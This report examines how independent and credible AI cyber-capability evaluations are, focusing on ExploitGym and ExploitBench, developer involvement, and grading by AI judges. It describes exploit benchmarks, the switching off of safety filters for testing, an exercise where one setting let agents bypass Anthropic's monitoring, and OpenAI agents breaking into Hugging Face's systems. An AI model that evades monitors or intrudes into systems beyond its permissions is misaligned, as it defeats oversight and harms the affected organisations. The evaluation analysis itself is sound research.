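# Independence and credibility of AI cyber-capability evaluations built by several institutions

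## How AI cyber capability is tested and who takes part

A cyber-capability evaluation tests how well an AI system can carry out computer-security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program (a vulnerability) or turning that flaw into a working attack (an exploit). A vulnerability on its own may only crash a program, but an exploit uses it to do something the program's owner never allowed, such as running the attacker's own code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models.

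Universities, AI companies, security contractors and government institutes all build tests of AI cyber capability, and increasingly they build them together. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model under test, often takes part. It may supply the model, pay for its use, or have employees among the authors, and it also has a large stake in the score. How much a reader should trust the result depends partly on who did which job, so this section describes the jobs first.

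### What a test consists of

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from hacking contests. Evaluators hide a secret string of text, the flag, where an ordinary user of the system can't read it, so anyone who produces the flag has got past the protection.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used this format at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. For example, a task might use an isolated machine running a small web service with a flaw in it, with the flag in a file that the service should keep private. The evaluators give the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for sending commands. The model writes a command, a controller program passes it to the machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. The attempt succeeds if the model finds the flag within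 30 commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, solved 11 of 50 tasks, though that result is now out of date.

Every part of that small example is a choice, and those choices can differ widely between benchmarks. Two benchmarks from May 2026 both gave models a known, already repaired vulnerability and asked for a working exploit, but *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) has 41.

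Evaluations differ in the software they target and in whether its defences stay on. ExploitGym has 520 tasks in everyday programs and libraries, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. ExploitBench covers only V8. For the main ExploitGym experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences, then re-ran the successful tasks with them on. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley left V8's defences on throughout.

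The two benchmarks also give the model different information. ExploitGym provides the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. ExploitBench provides the patch and a description of the flaw but no separate triggering input, though many of the patches include a test that partly serves the same purpose.

A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators run it inside agent software, which lets it use tools and work over many steps. Wang and colleagues paired each model with the agent software its developer recommends, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Lee and Brumley wrote one plain program for every model because they wanted to measure the model rather than the software around it. As a check, they also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 inside Codex CLI. The average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10, and the model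 completed an exploit for one bug where it had stopped one step short with the plain program.

The budget also differs between benchmarks, with ExploitGym allowing two hours per task and ExploitBench allowing 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because a model on slow servers gets fewer steps, and they point to a roughly eightfold spread in steps between models in ExploitGym. Slow servers can't explain all of that spread, because Claude Opus 4.7, which was at the bottom of the range with 54 calls per task, also stopped after an average of 14 minutes, often because it had judged the flaw unexploitable. Average calls divided by average minutes gives a range of about two to five calls a minute across models, so the slow ones are still at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one. Turn limits are also biased, since some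 models write about three times as much per turn as others.

The grader is the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In ExploitGym, the model must capture a flag by using the intended flaw. An agent judge, a second AI system, reads the record of the attempt to decide whether the model used that flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, and the judge accepted 120 of them. Instead of an AI judge, Lee and Brumley used grading programs that check 16 separate abilities, for instance by placing a random number in memory and testing whether the exploit can read it.

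The evaluations also differ in how they report scores. Wang and colleagues count tasks solved in a single attempt, and their best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of 898 (17%). Lee and Brumley pool three attempts and report how far up a ladder of abilities the model got. The same model reached the top on 18 of 41 bugs (44%). Given this and the other differences above, the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

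### What the scores are used for

Developers use cyber-capability evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, a company usually sets in advance a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards, then tests the model and judges whether it has reached that level. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Companies often test before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release.

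No single score settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum recommends weighing several tests together, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. The thresholds also use words like "significant" and "meaningful", so the developer decides what counts. A benchmark result is therefore one input to a judgement made by the company whose product is at stake. That company can have reasons to want a low score, which would mean fewer restrictions, as well as a high one, which would suggest a better product.

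Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to selected users. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, give the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They add that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough at the time. Anthropic based its decision on internal testing, and the outside measurements came afterwards.

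Governments want test results to judge national risk. The government bodies involved include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models, and that leading AI companies were complaining that government testing was largely improvised.

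Benchmark scores also help sell products. Anthropic's post on exploit benchmarks warns about Mythos Preview, but it also announces that the model beat every other model tested on three of them. Security firms have their own reasons to publicise results. Brumley, who holds posts at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, presented ExploitBench in Bugcrowd's announcement as a way to replace hype about Mythos with data. Bugcrowd released the benchmark alongside training environments meant to improve models at this kind of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, and the company described targeted training with "industry model partners". These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but an academic affiliation on a paper shows only part of what its authors have at stake.

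### The roles, and who fills them

One organisation can do everything in an evaluation, or eight can each do one job.

- The funder pays for salaries, computers and use of the models. Payment can come as credits, which let researchers use a developer's model without a bill.
- The task designer picks the vulnerabilities, writes the instructions and sets the rules.
- The supplier of targets provides the flawed software, and often the record of how each flaw came to light. Much of ExploitGym's raw material comes from Google's public bug-finding programmes, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the models tested.
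- The supplier of the model is normally its developer. For a public model this may involve nothing more than selling access.
- The runner operates the model on the tasks and collects the records. Whoever does this controls the settings and sees failed runs that never reach print.
- The grader decides what counts as success, whether by hand, by a program or through an AI judge. ExploitGym's judges ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models.
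- The author analyses the results and chooses the words. Two of the five people behind Anthropic's post, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, are also co-authors of ExploitGym.
- The publisher decides when the result comes out, and whether it comes out at all.

The main ways of sharing these jobs look like this.

| Arrangement | Example | Who did what |
|---|---|---|
| Universities with developers as co-authors | ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues | Authors at four academic institutions designed it; co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access and helped run some experiments |
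| Academics with donated credits | ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley | Authors at Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd designed the tasks and graders and wrote the paper; Anthropic gave credits |
| A developer with a contractor | Google DeepMind and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), described by Rodriguez and colleagues | Pattern Labs supplied 50 unpublished tasks and its testing platform; Google DeepMind ran its own model and wrote the paper |
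| A developer with its own fellows | SCONE-bench, described by Cheng and colleagues | Anthropic built it with its Fellows Program and MATS, a research-training programme, then ran its own models on an updated version |
| A developer with a security vendor | CyberSOCEval | Meta and the security company CrowdStrike built it together, to test defensive work |
| A testing company | FrontierCyber | Irregular builds the tasks and tests developers' models on them |
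| Government institutes | UK AISI and US CAISI | Government staff test models that developers supply |

SCONE-bench measures how well AI models can attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. A model's score is the amount of money it steals in simulation. Of these examples, SCONE-bench comes closest to having one organisation fill every role.

Two accounts of ExploitBench differ on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic provided credits but had no involvement in the measurements, and that they alone conducted all the experiments. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to the ExploitBench authors, who verified them. The accounts may describe different sets of runs, because Cheng and colleagues take their figures from the benchmark's website, where the only model besides Mythos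 Preview to complete any exploit did so on two bugs, compared with one in Lee and Brumley's paper. But neither group mentions separate sets of runs. The disagreement extends to the headline result, which came from Mythos Preview, a Claude model. It matters because checking transcripts supplied by a developer, though useful, is not equivalent to running the test.

### Why institutions combine

Few people can write these exploits or judge whether a successful one reflects skill or luck. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a given V8 bug, even after it has published the fix. In one ExploitBench run, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with another exploit writer and dismissed as too complex to work reliably. Recognising what the model had done took someone with that experience. ExploitGym needed similar expertise to check its AI judges. Two authors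 separately reviewed 59 successful attempts and labelled whether each had used the intended flaw.

Developers control access to the models. Lee and Brumley could use eight of their nine models through ordinary public access, but could use Mythos Preview only under an agreement with Anthropic. Safety filters can also prevent outsiders from testing what a public model can do. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. An outsider with an ordinary account would therefore have measured the effect of the filters rather than the model's capability. Evaluators need the developer's consent to have the filters switched off, and the developer sets the terms.

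Money is the next obstacle. A single ExploitBench run with Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average, and about $299 in a variant where the software prompts the model to keep going. Running both variants three times on each of the 41 bugs costs roughly $62,000 for one model. A company can waive that bill at little cost to itself, but a university group would have to find the money.

Realistic targets are also hard to find. Once a task's solution is public, a model may have seen it in training, so Google DeepMind used tasks that the contractor Pattern Labs had kept private. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* goes further by replacing staged puzzles with real phones, routers and databases that have no planted flaws. Such a test needs racks of devices, a way to return each one to the same starting state, and experts to interpret partly successful attempts. Irregular argues that established benchmarks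 are becoming too easy to show what the strongest models can do. It has an obvious interest in saying so because it builds harder ones, though Axios cites a similar warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Irregular also works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the firm best equipped to build a demanding test may depend on business from the companies whose models it tests.

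## What independence and credibility mean for an evaluation

Whether a testing company like Irregular is independent of the developers it works with depends on what "independent" means. An evaluation is independent to the extent that the people who design, run, grade and publish it are not controlled by, or dependent on, anyone with a stake in the result. It is credible to the extent that a reader has good reason to believe the result. Independence usually helps credibility, but a very independent evaluation can still have little credibility, and vice versa.

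### First-, second- and third-party assessment

Auditors check whether an organisation or product meets a standard, and they classify audits by who conducts them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the conventional categories. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, one party to a contract checks the other, as when a customer inspects a supplier or hires someone to do it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the checking, usually against a standard fixed in advance.

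Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, define the parties differently, even though Raji is an author of both papers. They call contractors second-party auditors and require a third party to have no contractual relationship with the audited company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, also counts consultancies under contract with a developer as second parties. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, more permissively allow a third party to be a for-profit firm that the developer pays, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the findings, though they would prefer a system without direct payment. They exclude a developer's internal audit department, however separate it is from the product teams.

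A security firm that a developer hires to attack its model is a second party under one definition and possibly a third party under another. The classification of ExploitBench also depends on the definition. Its headline result isn't third-party work under the strict one, because Lee and Brumley needed Anthropic's agreement to use Mythos Preview.

The label "third-party" can also mislead. pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job candidates, paid academics to audit its product, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting paper. The paper passed peer review, and pymetrics marketed the work as a third-party audit. Other researchers protested this in an open letter. Raji and colleagues warn that if the audited company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access, and little has to happen after the audit, a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable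 from first-party audit". A reader judging an evaluation therefore needs to know which freedoms the evaluators had.

### Six kinds of independence

Organisational independence means that the evaluators work for someone other than the developer, and that the developer can't direct or dismiss them. Evaluators on the developer's staff lack it, even if their department reports directly to the board.

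Evaluators are financially independent if their income doesn't come from the developer, or at least if someone else collects the money and chooses who does the work. A fee tied to the result destroys that independence, and so does heavy reliance on one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often draw the line at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist tester would struggle to stay under that limit because so few companies build frontier models. There is good evidence from other industries that payment matters. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Free credits are a weaker tie than a salary, but a university group still depends on the donor if it can't afford the runs without them.

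Evaluators control the method if they choose the tasks, settings and grading rules and decide which runs to repeat. They can take advice and still keep that control. Wang and colleagues ran each model in the agent software its developer recommends, which would be a problem only if the developers could have insisted on it. The pymetrics auditors gave up some control by letting the company help frame the questions, in what they called a "cooperative audit".

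Independent access means evaluators can test whatever their question requires, without an interested party choosing what they see. They lose it when the developer decides which version of the model to provide, which safety filters stay on, or when access ends. In the summer of 2026, the non-profit testing group METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days but could not query the model involved. Brundage and colleagues treat access as separate from independence, since an outsider can be free of conflicts of interest and still see very little. Access belongs on this list because whoever controls it determines what evaluators can find.

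Evaluators control publication when they decide whether, when and in what words the results appear. They can still let a developer correct errors or remove the details of a working exploit, but they lose that control if the developer has a veto or a confidentiality agreement covers the findings. HireVue, another hiring company, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of only one of its assessments, then required readers to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report.

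The last kind of independence concerns the evaluators as individuals. Evaluators are independent in this sense if they own no shares in the developer, have no close relatives who do, haven't recently worked there and don't need its favour for their next job or project. Authors disagree about how much of this to demand. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, endorse excluding anyone who has direct shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate relative does. Brundage and colleagues would apply a ban only to the person leading an audit and ask the others to disclose such holdings, because many of the best-qualified people hold shares, and former employees of a private company can't easily sell them at short notice.

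Researchers disagree more sharply over whether evaluators can stay independent while working inside a developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, think they can if the developer may redact only sensitive information and the evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues see the same arrangement as an early sign of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees.

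Charnock and colleagues have one encouraging precedent. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting routed an agent's activity around the monitoring entirely. METR described some of the weaknesses as "highly non-obvious" without inside knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR depended on Anthropic for everything it saw, yet it still found and reported unwelcome facts. But Anthropic had invited the exercise and could fix the flaws, so a finding that threatened a product launch would be a harder test of the arrangement.

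### Independent of whom?

An evaluator can be independent of one party but not another. The developer of the tested model has an obvious stake in the result, but so do its rivals, governments and security vendors.

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but its government may want domestic companies to look strong, or may want powerful hacking tools for its own agencies. A security vendor gains customers if AI attackers seem frightening. Bugcrowd, which released training environments alongside ExploitBench, would also gain if developers competed on that benchmark. Staff at a rival AI company aren't controlled by the tested developer, but they have their own employer's interests to consider.

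Lawmakers, like researchers, differ on what makes an evaluator independent. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Ohio bill that would license evaluators who can show independence from the AI industry, a test that any rival developer would fail. According to Raji and colleagues, the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act counted auditors as independent even when the audited company chose and paid them.

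Besides financial and employment ties, Kalkar and colleagues include political and ideological conflicts of interest, though they concede that nobody has a good way to gauge these. Someone who has argued for years that AI will transform hacking has a reason to welcome a high score even if no company pays them.

### Five threats to independence

Accountants have dealt with these problems for much longer than AI researchers. The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2023) requires accountants to identify, evaluate and address five kinds of threat to their independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. All five have counterparts in a cyber evaluation.

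- Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the evaluator's judgement. A testing company that hopes for a contract on the developer's next model has such an interest, and so does one that hopes to sell the developer something else. Raji and colleagues cite a study of vehicle emissions in which test stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed.
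- Self-review arises when people assess their own earlier work. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on the basis of internal tests. An employee who took part in that decision and then helped to write an outside benchmark would have a reason to read the new results as confirming the old ones.
- Advocacy means promoting a client's or employer's position to the point where objectivity suffers. Suppose a contractor appears at a product launch to endorse the developer's claim that its model is too dangerous for general release. The contractor will then find it awkward to report that the model performs much like its competitors.
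- Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the evaluator too sympathetic. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, also cited by Raji and colleagues, found inspectors more lenient with organisations they had inspected before. The difficulty is that repeated contact also builds expertise. Someone who has run a developer's agent software for a year will get more out of the model than a newcomer.
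- Intimidation covers real or perceived pressure. Researchers at New York University who studied Facebook's advertising received a legal demand to stop. In a cyber evaluation the developer may need no lawyers, since it can simply switch the safety filters back on or close the account.

IESBA's guide adds that an auditor must both have independence of mind and be seen to be independent. Readers can't inspect anyone's state of mind, so they have to go by the ties and safeguards they can see, even if this can seem unfair to an honest evaluator with an awkward tie.

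### Why an independent test can still be wrong

Several other qualities affect whether a result is credible. Validity means the test measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability means repeating the test under the same conditions gives the same result. Competence is the evaluators' skill in carrying it out. Kalkar and colleagues warn against confusing competence with validity, since a skilled person can apply a bad method perfectly.

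ExploitGym's grading shows that a measure can be reliable without being valid. A program that only counted captured flags would return the same total every time anyone ran it on the same records. But if the agent judge was right to reject so many of GPT-5.5's flags, that total would greatly overstate how often the model exploited the intended flaw.

Independence doesn't guarantee any of these qualities. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between ethnic groups. It therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Cyber evaluations can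 also go wrong if an unaffiliated team measures a model's safety filters and mistakes the result for the model's capability.

Developers' own tests can be accurate. In 2018 it emerged that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Internal teams often have the best access to information. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, no first-party auditors lacked necessary data or technical details, while 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. The groups were tiny (12, 16 and 11 people), so the exact percentages mean little. But internal teams cannot always publish what they find. About 30% of the first- and second-party auditors said they could disclose their results half the time or less. Raji and colleagues also point to Google blocking its own researchers from publishing critiques of large language models,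 and to reports that Facebook suppressed internal warnings about bias and misinformation. Individual first-party tests may therefore be accurate even though the published ones, taken together, give a distorted picture.

An evaluator's stake in the result can make the answer it wants much less credible and the opposite answer more credible. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is equally likely to be above or below a danger threshold, and an independent test gets it wrong 10% of the time in either direction. A reader can be 90% confident in either answer. Now suppose a developer that wants a "safe" answer runs its own test, which passes 98% of safe models but also 50% of dangerous ones. If the developer reports "safe", the chance that the model is safe is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or about 66%. If it reports "dangerous", the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.02), or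 about 96%.

Readers can judge a result's credibility by whether it goes against the developer's interest only if they know which result the developer would prefer. In cyber evaluations, that is often unclear. A company that reports its model is alarmingly good at hacking may also be advertising the model, so the report doesn't necessarily go against the company's interest.

### Four hypothetical cases

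The six properties are easiest to tell apart when some hold and others fail. In the table, independence means only the evaluator's independence from the tested developer, and every case assumes that the developer isn't funding the study itself.

| Property | Outside team without the strongest model | Developer's employee as co-author, no veto | Rival developer | Academic who needs future goodwill |
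|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Money | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Method | Yes | Yes, if the others decide | Yes | Yes |
| Access | No | At the developer's discretion | Public models only | At the developer's discretion |
| Publication | Yes | Yes, if no veto exists in practice | Yes | Yes on paper |
| Personal ties | Yes | No, for the employee | Usually | No |

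An outside team may work independently and pay for ordinary accounts. Its results may be entirely credible as a measure of public models. But if the developer is withholding its most capable model, the results provide little evidence of how dangerous that model is, so the team should limit its claims to public models.

The second case is a university project with one co-author from the tested company. Without a veto, the employee can't suppress a bad result, but they can still suggest settings that favor the model, argue for softer wording or explain away a failure. Sometimes they will be right, because they know the model better than anyone else on the team. Their salary and career remain tied to the developer even if the universities fund everything else. If the company must approve its staff's publications and can withhold approval until the text changes, it has a veto regardless of what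 the authors agreed among themselves. This arrangement is still better than the pymetrics audit, where the company also paid for the work.

A rival developer scores well in the table because the table measures an evaluator's obligations to the tested company, not the evaluator's own interests. A rival owes that company nothing, but it has an obvious reason to make a competitor's model look weak or reckless. It could do so without falsifying anything, for instance by putting less effort into elicitation (the prompts, tools and attempts that bring out a model's best performance). Whether rivals working together would restrain one another is a separate question from whether any one of them is independent.

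The academic in the last column has a university salary, a public grant and full control of the paper, so a check of contracts and funding would find nothing wrong. But the academic's next project needs early access to the same developer's unreleased model, and the company can refuse without giving a reason. Brundage and colleagues argue that separating payment from results isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. In IESBA's terms, this is a self-interest threat, and it becomes an intimidation threat if the academic feels under pressure, even if the company has never hinted at any. A statement that the developer had no role in the study could be true and still not disclose either threat.

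## How ExploitGym divided the work between universities and AI companies

ExploitGym is a larger example of a university project with AI developers' employees among its authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had employees on the author list and models in the test, and Anthropic ran the test on its own strongest model, which scored highest. How much this should worry a reader depends on what the companies did and how much that could have changed the scores. Wang and colleagues published enough detail to work out some of these effects, but not all.

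### The test and its results

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 520 are in everyday software from 161 projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. The rest are in V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets information about the flaw and a working copy of the program to experiment on. The real target runs separately, and the model can attack it repeatedly within its two-hour limit and reset it after a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues blocked internet access except for downloads of standard software packages, so that models couldn't search the web for a solution.

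An attempt succeeds only if the model captures the flag and the agent judge finds that the model used the intended flaw, since software often has several flaws. The judge also receives any files the model wrote, and it rejects exploits copied from published ones.

In the table below, "both" means that one judge running on Claude Opus 4.6 and another on GPT-5.5 assessed each captured flag, and people settled any disagreements. The results are for software with its standard defences off, except in the column for re-runs with them on.

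| Model | Developer | Flags captured | Successes | Successes with defences on | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 226 | 157 | 45 | Claude only |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 210 | 120 | 21 | Both |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 65 | 54 | 3 | Both |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 36 | 15 | 0 | Claude only |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 12 | 0 | Both |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9 | 7 | 0 | Both |
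| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 11 | 4 | 0 | Both |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are so far ahead of the other models that company involvement is very unlikely to explain the gap. The order of these two is less certain, because Mythos Preview's 37-task lead comes almost entirely from everyday software, where it solved 107 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71. Mythos Preview also led in V8, by 38 to 27, but GPT-5.5 led in the Linux kernel, by 22 to 12, so outside everyday software they were nearly tied, at 50 and 49.

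### Who did what

The paper has 16 authors. Nine are academics: three each from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, two from UC Santa Barbara and one from Arizona State University. The other seven are employees of Google (three), Anthropic (two) and OpenAI (two). The first four and last five authors listed are all academics. In computer science, the people who did most of the work are usually listed first and those who supervised it last, so the order fits the authors' account of their roles.

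In a footnote, Wang and colleagues credit the academic authors with designing the benchmark and the experimental method. They credit the companies with giving feedback on the design, arranging access to their models and helping to run "select experiments". The footnote lists contributions by group, so a reader can't tell whether a particular Anthropic employee commented on a draft or operated the model. Wang and colleagues also don't describe what the companies' feedback changed.

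Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), an article on a security news site, describes how the project began. Zhun Wang and others at Berkeley had released CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks on analysing known vulnerabilities, in 2025 and were planning an evaluation of exploitation. Separately, in early February 2026, Nico Schiller's adviser at the Max Planck Institute suggested testing whether the strongest models could build exploits, an idea that came after discussions with Google researchers. Schiller had started on a prototype when one of the CyberGym authors gave a talk at the institute, and the two groups found they had similar plans. The paper came out in May, after about three more months of work.

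Google researchers were therefore involved in discussions before there was any design to give feedback on. This is consistent with the footnote, since discussing an idea differs from designing a benchmark, and the Berkeley group had arrived at much the same idea separately. But a reader who saw only the footnote would probably think Google became involved later than it did.

Accounts also differ on how many of the tests the companies ran. Wang and colleagues identify company-run experiments for only two Claude models. The Max Planck Society, which the institute belongs to, has described a larger role for the companies. In May, its *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the researchers had "commissioned tests from Anthropic and OpenAI". A version updated in July, *AI agents and cybersecurity*, states that the companies carry out ExploitGym tests themselves, in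 coordination with the benchmark's developers.

The July wording may refer to later tests of newer models. The May wording is harder to reconcile with the paper, although the same article also describes the research team as doing the testing. Wang and colleagues are more specific and were closer to the work, so their account is more reliable. But if OpenAI did run GPT-5.5, both leading scores came from the models' own developers.

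### Anthropic's runs of its own models

Cheng and colleagues state that Anthropic ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Wang and colleagues call them "experiments run by Anthropic". Whoever runs the trials can notice a bad setting early, decide which broken attempts to restart and perhaps use faster servers. Each of these would tend to raise the score.

Readers can check for some of these effects. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview unusually fast service, the model could have fitted more steps into its two hours, but it averaged 2.8 calls a minute, compared with 5.4 for GPT-5.5. Calls vary in length, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it shows no sign of special treatment. Wang and colleagues also set nearly every model to its highest available level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. They don't report how many attempts anyone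 restarted or discarded, so readers can't tell how large that effect could be.

The academics could have checked Anthropic's work by running Opus 4.6 themselves, since anyone could buy access to it, and comparing their results with the company's. A close match would have given some reassurance about the results for Mythos Preview, which the academics had no way to test alone. ExploitGym reports no such comparison.

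Wang and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 without Anthropic running it, and it solved 7 tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. This is very weak evidence that Anthropic got more out of its models than outsiders could, because Opus 4.7 often gave up early and was the only model that Wang and colleagues deliberately ran below its highest effort level.

Wang and colleagues also omit Mythos Preview's estimated cost and exact version name, which they give for every other model. These omissions don't change the score, but they prevent outsiders from working out what a success costs or confirming that a later test uses the same version of the model.

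### One judge instead of two

Wang and colleagues write that two agent judges scored every successful attempt, but a footnote makes an exception for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which only the Claude judge assessed. The exception covers 262 of the 575 captured flags. A Claude model alone decided how many of another Claude model's flags would count, and if it was too lenient, it raised Anthropic's score. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but confidentiality is a plausible reason, because using both judges would have meant sending records from an unreleased Anthropic model to OpenAI.

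Two ExploitGym authors audited the judges on 59 attempts that had captured a flag, setting one aside because neither could decide. Of the remaining 58, 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had used something else. The GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts matched theirs in all 58 cases. The Claude judge's matched in 56, and in the other two it wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw, an error rate of about 7% on the 28 attempts it should have rejected.

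For Mythos Preview, Claude accepted 157 of the 226 captured flags and rejected 69. If Claude misses 2 in every 28 unrelated exploits, those 69 rejections are only the ones it caught, and the full number of unrelated exploits is

69 / (1 − 2/28) ≈ 74.

About 5 of the accepted successes would then be spurious, leaving about 152 genuine ones.

Twenty-eight is a small sample, so the true error rate could be considerably higher. The 95% confidence interval for 2 errors out of 28 extends to about 23.5%. At that rate, there would have been 69 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 90 unrelated exploits, and Claude would have wrongly accepted about 21 of them. Mythos Preview would then have about 136 genuine successes, still more than GPT-5.5's 120. For its count to fall to 120, Claude would have to accept about 35% of unrelated exploits. At that error rate, an audit of this size would find two or fewer mistakes less than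 one time in a thousand.

This calculation assumes that Claude never rejected a genuine success. Claude made no such mistake in the audit. If it did elsewhere, Mythos Preview's real total would be higher than the estimate.

A bigger concern is that the audited attempts may not be representative of Mythos Preview's. Wang and colleagues sampled across models and types of software, but they don't say how many of the 58 attempts came from Mythos Preview. They found that models that strayed from the intended flaw most often switched to a more powerful one nearby in the code. A stronger model might find nearby flaws that are harder for a judge to distinguish from the intended one. Claude might also be more easily persuaded by another Claude model's account of its own work, though the audit didn't test this.

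Both judges scored all 313 flags from the other five models, which provides a separate check. They disagreed on only 19 (6%). Neither judge was noticeably more lenient, and the people who settled the disagreements accepted about as many flags as they rejected. Using Claude alone would therefore have changed the overall total very little. At the same rate, the judges would have disagreed on about 14 of Mythos Preview's flags. Even if Claude had wrongly accepted all 14, Mythos Preview would still have had 143 successes.

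Grading has more influence on the size of the lead. On captured flags, which don't depend on an AI judge, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by only 226 to 210. The gap widened because Claude accepted 69% of Mythos Preview's flags, while the two judges accepted 57% of GPT-5.5's. With GPT-5.5's acceptance rate, Mythos Preview would have finished with 129 successes. The difference in acceptance rates may well be real, since GPT-5.5 may stray from the intended flaw more often. The Claude judge also accepted only 15 of Opus 4.6's 36 flags, so it wasn't lenient with every Claude model. Having the GPT-5.5 judge or human experts grade a random sample of Mythos Preview's attempts would have been a much better test of leniency than these comparisons.

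Wang and colleagues had good reasons to use successes rather than flags as their main measure. Counting successes lets them compare models on the same flaw, and it suits a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is. The choice widened Anthropic's lead, but it also made both leading models look less capable than the flag counts do.

### Extra instructions for Mythos Preview

All the models received the same prompt, but Mythos Preview also had what Wang and colleagues call "adjusted prompting" in a file named CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads when it starts and treats as standing instructions. The paper does not reproduce the file or explain why the model needed it.

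Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, write that all models ran with identical prompts. Carlini and Nasr co-wrote both accounts, so they were in a position to know about the file. Cheng and colleagues may have meant only the main prompt, but a reader of Anthropic's account would not learn that its model had received anything extra.

If the file had any effect, it probably raised the score, since people rarely write instructions to make a model do worse. It might have contained advice on organising a long attempt or an instruction not to give up too soon. It might also have included a reminder to use the intended flaw, which would have made more flags count as successes without making the model any better at exploitation. More innocently, it may have contained only a description of the test environment or an instruction to stay inside it.

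The judge calculation can't put a limit on the file's effect. The audit measured how often a judge misread an attempt, but nobody reported how Mythos Preview performed without the file, or how GPT-5.5 performed with a similar one. To explain the entire lead over GPT-5.5, the file would have to account for 37 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes, or nearly a quarter, which seems like a lot for one set of instructions.

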